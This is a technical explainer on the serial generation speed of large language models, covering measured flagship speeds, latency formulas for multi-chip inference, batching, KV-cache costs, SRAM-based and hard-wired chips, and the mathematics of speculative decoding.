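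The minimum speeds in OpenAI's Fast mode, which cover about two years of models, don't rise steadily either. They are above 80 tokens per second for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, above 50 for the main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and above 80 again for GPT-5.6 Sol. These minimums apply to a premium service, so they are only indirect evidence about standard speeds.

Flagship speeds therefore seem to have mostly stayed between about 20 and 80 tokens per second, with recent models in the upper half of that range. If Fable 5.2 achieves Anthropic's full 30% speedup, it could slightly exceed the range. There are too few measurements to rule out a slow upward trend. Some well-known models have also been much faster. MEO Advisors lists GPT-5 Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, at 195 tokens per second in June 2026, though OpenAI had released several newer models by then.

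Models of a given ability have clearly become faster. gpt-oss-120b is more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, and it generates 358 tokens per second, between 7 and 18 times as fast as GPT-4-1106. The fastest speed customers can buy for a near-flagship model has also increased. Developers appear to have used much of their progress in efficiency to offer better or cheaper models at about the same speed, although customers willing to use a weaker model can now get a very fast one.

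### What a speed figure leaves out

The biggest thing the older measurements leave out is reasoning that the user can't see. At the highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis waited 265 seconds for GPT-6 Astra's first token and 191 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1's, compared with under three seconds for each at the lowest setting. The speeds of 66 and 69 tokens per second cover only the text that arrived after these waits, so they don't directly measure how fast the models reasoned. If Astra reasoned at the same 66 tokens per second, it wrote about 17,500 tokens before the user saw anything.

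The new method should fix much of this because it times the whole request and counts hidden reasoning tokens. But Artificial Analysis has to rely on the provider's count of those tokens, which outsiders can't check.

Serial speed, even when measured accurately, doesn't account for how much a model needs to write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both running at maximum effort, tied on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. At their October speeds, Astra would take about 7 minutes to write that much and Fable 5.1 about 19, although Fable 5.1 generates slightly more tokens per second. Both models write about 20 times as fast as people speak.

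Speeds are also hard to compare because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Before November, Artificial Analysis avoided this problem by counting every model's text with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It now uses each provider's own count, which matches what customers pay for but makes speeds harder to compare between companies. The speed ratio has the same weakness, since it assumes three quarters of a word per token for every model.

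Speed also depends on how busy the service is. OpenAI advertises Fast mode as more consistent than its standard service during peak demand, which suggests that standard customers wait longer then. Because the published figure is an average over five days, someone who uses a model only during busy hours could see consistently lower speeds.

Long prompts can slow writing down too, because the chip has more saved results to read for each new token. The headline figure from Artificial Analysis gives the same weight to a 1,000-token prompt as to a 100,000-token one, and its longest single prompts are about a tenth of the length GPT-6 Astra accepts. An agent that has worked on a large project for hours and filled most of that space may therefore write more slowly than the headline figure. OpenAI charges 1.5 times the usual output price for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which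 is consistent with such requests costing more to serve.

Some providers speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead. This works better when the text is predictable, so a model may write routine code faster than an unusual argument. Artificial Analysis varies its prompts partly for this reason. Some providers also store a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model faster but can make its answers worse. The same open-weight model may therefore differ in quality as well as speed between providers, so Artificial Analysis separately tests the accuracy of some of these services.

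## What limits the speed of a single stream

To write one token, a cluster of chips has to read the model's weights from memory, multiply by them, and exchange partial results. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond a certain cluster size, more chips slow a stream down. In a 2025 paper for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, could reach at most 234 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 chips. Later work suggests that faster exchanges could raise this limit several times over, although conventional software falls far short of the higher figures.

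### One decoding step on a cluster

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to split the model over several chips. The usual choice for speed is tensor parallelism, which gives each chip a piece of every weight matrix. Each chip reads its piece from memory and multiplies it by the numbers for the current token. This produces only part of the result, so the chips exchange their parts and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce. The next multiplication can't start until the complete sum arrives. Like Llama 2 70B, this model needs about 320 multiplications in a row, so the chips repeat this cycle about 320 times for every token.

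Operators can also put whole layers on different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism. This helps a large model fit into memory and lets several batches move through the chips at once. But a token still has to pass through every layer in order, so a single stream gets no faster.

### Reading the weights on one chip

The simplest case is a single chip, a short text and a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Erdil writes the time per token as

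token latency = the larger of (p × P ÷ B) and (2 × P × b ÷ C)

where P is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes that store each weight, B is the memory bandwidth, b is the batch size, and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic, at one multiplication and one addition per weight. Only the larger term counts because the chip can calculate with some weights while it reads the next ones.

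Suppose an H100 had enough memory for all of Llama 3 70B. Reading its 140 gigabytes of weights at 3.3 terabytes per second would take about 42 milliseconds, which limits a single stream to 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Newer chips have a similar limit. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, no chip with this kind of memory can exceed a few tens of tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. The same calculation applies to phones. An 8-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight takes up 4 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second.

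Good software comes close to this limit for small models on one chip. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), by the developer of a program for running language models, calculates that Mistral 7B needs at least 14.1 milliseconds per token on a gaming graphics card. The program took 15.4 milliseconds. Larger chips such as the H100 are harder to use fully, and the program reached about 75% of the possible speed on Mixtral, a bigger model.

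### Adding chips

With N chips, each chip has to read only 1/N of the weights. The exchanges take longer, though, because more chips take part in them. In Erdil's simple version, the chips pass their partial sums around a ring. A ring of R chips needs R − 1 hops to add everything up and another R − 1 to send the total back to everyone. On a large cluster it is best to cut each weight matrix both lengthwise and crosswise, so that only about √N chips take part in each sum. This gives

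token latency = 2 × L × r × t × (√N − 1) + p × P ÷ (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer (four), and t is the time for one hop (about one microsecond). The formula assumes that the batch is small enough for the arithmetic to take no longer than the reading.

For Llama 3 70B, L × r × t is 0.32 milliseconds and p × P ÷ B is 42.4 milliseconds.

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
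|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 82 |

Going from one chip to eight makes the stream more than six times as fast, and going from eight to 26 makes it only another 50% faster. The stream is fastest at 26 chips, so buying more would not speed it up, and with 400 it is slower than with eight.

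The best cluster size is the point where the time saved by adding one more chip equals the time lost. Setting the slope of the latency formula to zero gives

best N = (p × P ÷ (L × r × t × B))^(2/3)

minimum token latency = 3 × (L × r × t)^(2/3) × (p × P ÷ B)^(1/3) − 2 × L × r × t

For Llama 3 70B, the first line gives (42.4 ÷ 0.32)^(2/3), or 26 chips, and the second gives about 4.3 milliseconds. If the first line gives less than one chip, a single chip is fastest.

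Erdil used the same formula for other models. All the figures are for the H100, which dates from 2022, so they show how the limit depends on the model but are not upper limits for current hardware.

| Model | Best number of chips | Tokens per second with that many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4, as reported by Patel and Wong in 2023 | 173 | 56 |

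The figure for GPT-4 is close to the 55 to 70 tokens per second of today's flagship models. This is probably a coincidence, since those models run on newer chips and their sizes are secret. The formula also seems to count all of GPT-4's weights for each token, although the architecture that Patel and Wong reported uses only some of them.

The formula doesn't account for chips loading the next weights into their small on-chip caches while they wait for an exchange to finish, which could raise the ceilings. Erdil estimates that 35 H100s together have enough cache to hold one layer of a 70-billion-weight model, so a cluster of that size could read weights during most of the time it spends waiting.

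### Rules of thumb

For large models, the last term of the minimum is small, which leaves

minimum token latency ≈ 3 × (L × r × t)^(2/3) × (p × P ÷ B)^(1/3)

Speed therefore grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes a stream only 26% faster, and a stream twice as fast needs eight times the bandwidth. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect as doubling the bandwidth, because it halves the amount to read. Halving the time per hop makes a stream 59% faster, so the delay between chips matters more than memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth matters more on a single device, as people who run models that way at home tend to think.

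Halving the number of exchanges per layer would also give 59%. Google's PaLM models came close to this by running each layer's attention and feedforward steps in parallel instead of one after the other.

A model's speed depends on its shape as well as its size. The number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Under the formula, doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the token latency, whereas doubling the width quadruples the number of weights but raises the latency by only 59%. This is because chips can split the work of a wide layer between them, but each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish.

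Developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. In one well-known family of models, the number of layers grew roughly as P^(1/4), where P is the number of weights. The layers then contribute a factor of (P^(1/4))^(2/3), or P^(1/6), to the minimum token latency, and reading the weights contributes a factor of P^(1/3). The product is P^(1/2), so latency grows with the square root of the number of weights, and a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

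Erdil checked the square-root rule against measurements of PaLM that Pope and colleagues at Google published in 2022. The best latencies were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the 4 milliseconds for the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. The rule is only approximate. The formula's ceilings make Llama 3 8B 4.1 times as fast as Llama 3 70B, while the square root of their size ratio is 3. Erdil warned against reading too much into the agreement with the PaLM measurements, because the formula leaves out several effects that should slow large models further.

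### Why operators batch streams together

Once a chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to many streams in almost no extra time. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through a small example with 16 weight matrices on an A100 chip. For one stream, reading took 330 microseconds and arithmetic took 1.6. For 256 streams, reading took 350 microseconds and arithmetic took 400. The step took about 20% longer but produced 256 tokens instead of one.

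Adding streams to a batch uses spare arithmetic capacity and lowers the cost per token without slowing any stream, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Setting the two terms of the single-chip formula equal gives the critical batch size at which this happens, p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 300 streams for an H100 at two bytes per weight. Beyond that size, adding streams slows all of them without lowering the cost per token further.

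Reiner Pope, who led the PaLM measurements and now runs the chip start-up MatX, said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*) that the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. He compared the server to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one departure waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, then another 20 for its first token. He thought that making users wait longer in a very cheap "slow mode" would save little, because beyond the critical batch size the remaining costs come from arithmetic and each stream's own saved results, and waiting longer reduces neither.

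Batching saves somewhat less in practice than in theory. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. It would have fallen by a factor of six if the cost of each step had stayed the same.

The 20-millisecond interval has a physical basis. To serve as many streams as possible, an operator fills the chips' memory with weights and saved results, and each step must read nearly all of it once. Pope put the read time at about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory and read about 20 terabytes per second, and said it has been near 20 milliseconds for several generations. One step every 15 to 20 milliseconds is 50 to 67 tokens per second, close to the measured speed of current flagships. This could explain why flagship speeds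 have changed so little since 2023. Memory size and bandwidth have grown together, so an operator who always fills the memory gets about the same speed from each new chip. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because outsiders don't know the batch sizes that the large companies use.

### Mixtures of experts and long texts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. The feedforward step in each layer consists of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For a single stream, the chips can skip the unused experts and read far fewer weights. In a batch, different tokens need different experts. If tokens pick experts at random, the average number of weights that the chips read in each step is

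weights read = attention weights + (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b) × feedforward weights + output weights

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. With s = 8, a lone stream reads an eighth of the feedforward weights, a batch of eight reads about two thirds, and a batch of 32 reads nearly all of them. A mixture of experts can therefore be very fast for one customer who pays for the whole cluster, but much of that advantage disappears at ordinary batch sizes.

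A mixture-of-experts model also needs a larger batch to use the chips well, because the chips read all the experts but each token uses only a few. Pope's rule for the batch size is about 300 streams times the ratio of total to active weights. He took the ratio to be 8 for a DeepSeek model, which gives about 2,400 streams. But the sizes he quoted for DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active weights out of 700 billion, imply a ratio of about 19 and a batch of about 5,700.

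For each new token, the GPUs must read the stream's saved results, called the KV cache, as well as the model's weights, and the cache grows with the length of the text. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, saves about 360 kilobytes per token. Erdil calculated that with 100,000 tokens of text, the GPUs read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token the model writes, on top of 244 gigabytes of weights. Batching doesn't reduce the cache reading per token, because each stream has its own cache. With more than about seven such streams in a batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights. At $2 per hour for an H100, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

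Some models are much worse in this respect. *LLM inference speed of light* gives the example of Command-R, which has 35 billion weights and saves 1.3 megabytes per token. At its maximum of 200,000 tokens, it must read 260 gigabytes of saved results for each new token, almost four times the size of its weights. Newer designs shrink the cache by letting several parts of the attention step share the same saved results or by compressing them. DeepSeek-V3 saves only about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, but its design requires more arithmetic.

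On a large cluster, long texts raise the cost of serving a stream more than they reduce its maximum speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, modelled Llama 3 405B on 128 chips. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered a lone stream's maximum speed by only 4%, from 776 to 743 tokens per second. But the caches filled the memory so quickly that the cluster's maximum throughput fell from 337,000 tokens per second to 16,000.

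### The price of a faster stream

Steinhardt argued in 2022 that speeding up a stream should be surprisingly cheap. He imagined each chip multiplying a square block of weights by a batch of streams. If the operator halves the length and width of the block and also halves the batch, each chip has an eighth as much arithmetic to do and a quarter as much data to move. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so each step takes a quarter of the time and the arithmetic units are busy for only half of it. The streams run four times as fast, and each token costs twice as much. More generally, using the chips k times less efficiently makes a stream k² times as fast.

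Under Steinhardt's rule, a hundredfold increase in speed would cost only ten times as much, but he noted that memory and network delays, which the rule leaves out, would eventually stop it from holding. He estimated that a model with 160 multiplications in a row would take about 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass on a large cluster of A100s, or 1,400 tokens per second. At a hundred times that speed, each multiplication would have to finish in about 0.04 microseconds, while he put these delays at one to two microseconds. The delays alone limit his example to between 3,000 and 6,000 tokens per second.

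Erdil's formula gives a longer delay than Steinhardt assumed because the delay grows with the size of the cluster. Steinhardt's example needed at least 512 chips. For a cluster of that size, Erdil's formula gives a delay of about 43 microseconds per exchange, while Steinhardt used 1.5. Much of the disagreement about how fast models could run comes from different estimates of this delay.

However, the simple formula underestimates the cost of speed. Under the formula, moving Llama 3 70B from one chip to 26 makes it ten times as fast and only 2.6 times as expensive per token. Erdil called this unrealistic, because the formula assumes that the network can carry any amount of data without slowing down. Each exchange carries data for every stream in the batch, and for 100 streams on a large model this can add about 16 microseconds. Over 320 exchanges, this adds about 5 milliseconds per token,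 which is more than the minimum latency. Operators who want speed therefore have to use smaller batches, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost of reading the weights.

Erdil's fuller version includes these effects and searches over cluster and batch sizes for the cheapest way to reach each speed. The results form a Pareto frontier, the set of setups for which more speed always costs more money. To guess which of these setups a provider would choose, he assumed that a token's value to customers grows as a power of its speed. A power of about 3 matched the 2024 market, which means customers would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. The table compares the fastest possible setup with the best value on this basis, although the paper's caption for the best-value figures gives a power of 4. Both sets of figures assume H100s at $2 per hour and speculative decoding,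 in which a small model guesses several tokens for the large one to check.

| Model | Fastest (tokens per second) | Chips | Best value (tokens per second) | Chips | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
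| GPT-4, as reported | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

The best-value speeds are between half and two thirds of the maximum. The fastest setups serve a single stream at a time, so their cost per token is far higher.

Measurements confirm that each chip's output falls steeply as the speed for each user rises. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second lowered each chip's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The tenfold gain in speed therefore raised the cost per token about 30 times, whereas Steinhardt's rule predicts a factor of just over three.

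The last few per cent of speed can require the most extra electricity per token. Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, a loss of 7%, lets a cluster produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same electricity. At the top speed the cluster serves only one user, and adding others barely slows that user's stream.

### How well the predictions fit

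Erdil compared his predictions with speeds that Artificial Analysis measured in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. These speeds are 41% and 64% of the simple formula's ceilings, which is reasonable given that providers also had to keep costs down. If an 8-billion-weight model runs at 400 tokens per second, the square-root rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-weight model and 56 for a 405-billion-weight model. These predictions also matched the leading providers' speeds.

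Groq's chips are a harder test of the cube-root rule, because they keep the weights in on-chip memory with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times that of an H100. If bandwidth were the only limit, they would be 24 times as fast. The cube-root rule predicts 2.9 times, and Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia provider.

The fuller version initially failed on Llama 3 70B. Even with one byte per weight, the leading provider was faster and cheaper than the frontier allowed. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something like it, which in his calculations could roughly halve the latency. He also mentioned that providers might have faster exchange software than he assumed. Both explanations are reasonable, but he couldn't distinguish between them with the data he used. Erdil says the model needed no adjustment to fit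 the evidence. That is fair for the latency formulas, which rest on published hardware figures, but less so for the best-value speeds, since he chose the power of 3 to match the market.

### What later work changes

More recent measurements suggest that the fuller version overestimated how long exchanges take. It assumed at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange, plus about 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication, which adds up to 3.5 milliseconds over 320 rounds, not counting the time spent reading weights. In *flash-comm*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) measured 2.5 microseconds for a one-kilobyte exchange on H100s and 3.3 on the newer B300s. Much of that time goes into checking that every chip is ready. Their software attaches the readiness signal to the data, and it shortened exchanges on eight B300s by a median of 29%.

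Users benefited much less, because the time per token fell by only 2% to 7%. In the workload Wang and colleagues examined, exchanges took 1.7 of the 14.7 milliseconds in each decoding step, so removing them altogether would have made the stream 13% faster. At ordinary commercial speeds, then, most of the time is spent on other work. Exchanges become the main limit only for operators who have already used many chips to shorten the reading.

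Davies and colleagues studied that extreme case and found far higher ceilings than Erdil. They assumed that an exchange between chips takes 0.2 microseconds on small clusters and 1.5 on larger ones, and that the delay otherwise doesn't depend on the number of chips, up to 128. Under these assumptions, adding chips always increases speed. For Llama 3 405B with 4,000 tokens of text, they got 86 tokens per second on eight chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Erdil's ceiling for Llama 3.1 405B was 122, even with speculative decoding. Faster memory accounts for part of the gap, but most of it comes from the shorter, constant delay.

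Davies and colleagues' assumptions describe what good engineering might achieve with specialised links between chips. Their delay of 0.2 microseconds is less than a tenth of what Wang and colleagues measured. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with three exchanges each, so every additional microsecond per exchange adds almost 0.4 milliseconds per token. If an exchange across 128 chips took 3 microseconds instead of 1.5, the ceiling would fall from 776 to about 540 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues also left out software overhead. They concluded that future hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to generate several tokens in parallel.

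Software overhead can greatly reduce speed. SemiAnalysis considered GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. For a single stream at half a byte per weight, the chips need to read only about 21 gigabytes per token, and together they can read 64 terabytes per second. If reading were the only limit, they could generate 3,047 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software was 256, less than a tenth of that, mainly because of the time spent starting and synchronising thousands of small programs. Erdil's simple formula leaves out this delay inside each chip, and his fuller version accounts for it only through the 4 microseconds per launch.

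A program called TileRT, which runs the whole model as one continuous process, reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, but it could serve only one request at a time. It used one byte per weight, so the memory would have allowed about 1,500 tokens per second. Better software can recover some of the lost speed, but even this specialised program reached only a third of that limit.

New chips alone will not close the gap. SemiAnalysis reports that memory bandwidth grows by a factor of two to three with each generation, while the delay before the first data arrives from memory has not improved. If the delays between chips also stayed the same, a single stream would get only 26% to 44% faster per generation under the cube-root rule.

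## Chips and decoding methods that make a stream faster

General-purpose AI chips have made single streams faster only slowly. Erdil calculated for Epoch AI that the top speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 (2017) to 152 on its H100 (2022), a gain of 45%. Chips designed for speed, methods that get several tokens out of one forward pass, and smaller models have all brought larger gains. The highest figures come from small models. A chip with an 8-billion-weight model built into it generates 17,000 tokens per second, according to its maker, while the fastest advertised speed for a model near the frontier is 750.

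### Keeping the weights on the chip

Reading the weights takes less time if they stay in SRAM, the memory inside the processor. SRAM is much faster than the separate memory where GPUs keep a model's weights, but it takes up far more space per byte and costs more. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of separate memory and only about 50 megabytes of SRAM, according to AI Central's *Cerebras*.

Cerebras gets more SRAM by making a much larger chip. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a silicon wafer, cut them apart and throw away the defective ones. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and routes around the defects. The chip is about the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* estimates that a wafer-sized system can read tens of petabytes per second from memory, about 1,000 times as much as a single chip.

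Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least four wafers. Each wafer holds some of the layers, and every token passes through the wafers in turn. At 10 petabytes per second, reading all the weights takes about 14 microseconds, which would allow 70,000 tokens per second if nothing else took time. Real speeds are far lower. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, reported 450 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight model in August 2024 and 1,800 for the 8-billion-weight one. The larger model reached about 2,000 that October on the same kind of chip, so the improvement presumably came from software.

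Even at 2,000 tokens per second, reading the weights on Cerebras hardware takes only about 3% of the 500 microseconds spent on each token. Most of the remaining time goes to a chain of about 320 multiplications, which take 1.6 microseconds each if every token needs its own forward pass.

The main drawback is limited memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill 23 wafers before the operator had stored any user's text. Er claims that the approach scales smoothly with model size, but larger models still run more slowly. In the 2024 figures, speed fell by a factor of four as models grew from 8 to 70 billion weights. In 2026, OpenAI's lightweight GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark ran at over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, compared with up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

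### Shortening the delay between chips

Groq's processors also keep weights in SRAM, but each is an ordinary-sized chip with little memory. Nvidia says the newest version holds 500 megabytes and reads 150 terabytes per second. It now sells the chips in a rack of 256, called the Groq 3 LPX, which holds 128 gigabytes in total. Splitting a model across so many chips would normally make communication between them very slow, so most of the engineering went into that communication.

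On an ordinary cluster, before each transfer, two chips have to choose a link, check that both ends are ready, and wait if another chip is using the link. A small batch has so little data to send that these steps can take longer than the transfer. On the LPX, the compiler, which turns the model into instructions for the chips, schedules every calculation and transfer to the clock tick before the model runs. Each chip sends its data at the scheduled moment, and the next chip uses it on arrival. The chips also send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready, so they can communicate while still calculating.

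Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX running Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion weights. The prompts were 100,000 tokens long, and the speed was almost the same with 10,000-token prompts. In Nvidia's own test on a set of coding problems, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the problems ran at over 5,500. With a fixed schedule, every forward pass should take about the same time, so the higher speed on code suggests that the system was also using speculative decoding, which works best on predictable text. Nvidia doesn't say whether the system used it.

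Nvidia (2026) claims that the LPX is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that this compares a private, pre-release system with services that were open to customers. Those services may have shared their chips among many users. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that one rack produces 11,000 tokens per second on the same model. If that is the total for all users, the rack's 256 chips can serve only about three streams at the measured speed.

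Large models are again a problem, because two trillion weights at half a byte each would fill about eight LPX racks. Nvidia therefore recommends pairing the LPX with its Rubin GPUs. In one arrangement, the GPUs handle attention and store the saved results, while the LPX handles the feedforward steps. This saves SRAM, but each token must travel between the racks many times. ServeTheHome reports that adding the LPX raises the speed for each user by up to five times at the fast end, while total efficiency falls as more work moves to the LPX. Nvidia's chart for a two-trillion-weight model is a projection, so it is weak evidence of how fast a frontier model would run.

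### Building one model into a chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to load them from separate memory. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on its first chip, the HC1, or about 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers and does four matrix multiplications in sequence per layer, so each of the 128 takes less than half a microsecond on average. Techzine reports 353 tokens per second for the same model on an Nvidia B200 and 1,981 on Cerebras hardware.

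Taalas fit the model onto one chip by storing most of its weights in three bits and the rest in six, instead of the common 16. Taalas acknowledges this made the answers somewhat worse. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor for the company, says the loss of quality is clear. The next version will use four bits. Llama 3.1 8B was also weak by 2024 standards, so the HC1 is better evidence of what hardware can do than of how fast a capable system can think.

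HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* notes that the chip can run only the model it was built for. Taalas does support small add-ons for fine-tuning, but being tied to one model is a serious limitation when developers replace their flagship models every few months. It matters less for a small model that does one job well enough for years.

Taalas told The Next Platform (2026) that its next chip could hold 20 billion weights, and that a model with trillions would need "few tens of chips". That seems optimistic, because one trillion weights would take 50 chips and two trillion would take 100. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and would need 21 chips. By a rough calculation, it would write about 4,000 tokens per second if each layer took as long as on the HC1 and each hop between chips took a microsecond. The true figure would probably be lower because the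 larger model's layers are wider. In August, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

Good software also increases speed on GPUs. According to its developers, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, runs DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, over four times the speed most providers achieve.

| Hardware | Model | Weights | Tokens per second in one stream | Kind of figure |
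|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Over 17,000 | Maker's measurement |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1,981 | Reported |
| Nvidia B200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 353 | Measured by Taalas |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,431 | Independent, pre-release system |
| Cerebras | Llama 70B | 70 billion | About 2,000 | Demonstration in 2024 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 | About 700 billion, 37 billion active | 230 | Operator's benchmark |
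| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | Secret | Up to 750 | Vendor's maximum |

### Speculative decoding

A model can't write five tokens in one forward pass, but it can check five in almost the same time as one, because small batches leave arithmetic capacity to spare. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described the standard method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023):

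1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one after another. The software records q, the probability that the draft model gave each token.
2. The large model reads all γ tokens in a single pass and computes p, its own probability for each.
3. The software goes through the tokens in order and accepts each with probability p ÷ q, or with certainty if p is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement at random, giving each possible token a weight of p − q, or zero if that is negative. If it accepts every token, it adds one more from the large model, which has already computed the probabilities for it.

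The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself. Suppose the next word must be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model gives 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" too often, so the software accepts only three quarters of those proposals (60 ÷ 80), and "cat" is the output 60% of the time. The software always accepts "dog", which the draft model proposes 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "cat" and substitutes "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%.

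The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. The method outputs a given token by accepting it from the draft with probability min(p, q) and by choosing it as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), and these always add up to p. Speculative decoding therefore can't make the answers worse, although a poor draft model wastes time.

The gain depends on the acceptance rate α, the chance that the software accepts any one draft token. In the example it is 80%. If α is the same for every token, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

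1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With four draft tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, speculative decoding produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the models and the prompt.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass with 4 draft tokens | Limit with very long drafts |
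|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 10 |

The real speed-up is smaller because the draft model takes time too. If one of its passes takes a fraction c of the time of a large one, then

speed-up = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + γ × c)

By Erdil's speed limits for the H100, Llama 3 8B takes about a quarter as long per token as Llama 3 70B. Drafting four tokens therefore takes nearly as long as one pass of the large model, and the speed-up falls from 3.4 to 1.7. The method works better when the two models differ more in size. In Erdil's full model, drafting with Llama 3 8B raises the best-value speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, but that of Llama 3 70B only from 69 to 95, a gain of 38% (he gives 66%). His formula leaves out the extra token that follows a fully accepted draft, so it slightly understates the benefit.

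Large batches reduce the gain further. With four draft tokens, the large model processes five positions per stream, so a batch of 60 streams requires as much arithmetic as a batch of 300 without drafting. That is roughly where an H100 runs out of spare capacity. In Erdil's results, speculative decoding lowers the best batch size for Llama 3.1 405B from 80 to 26.

Mixtures of experts cause another problem, because the five positions may need different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, five tokens together use almost half of the experts. The chip then reads about four times as many feedforward weights to produce 3.4 tokens, which cancels the saving on those weights. Some benefit should remain, because neighbouring tokens probably share experts more often than they would by chance, and the pass still saves on attention weights and exchanges.

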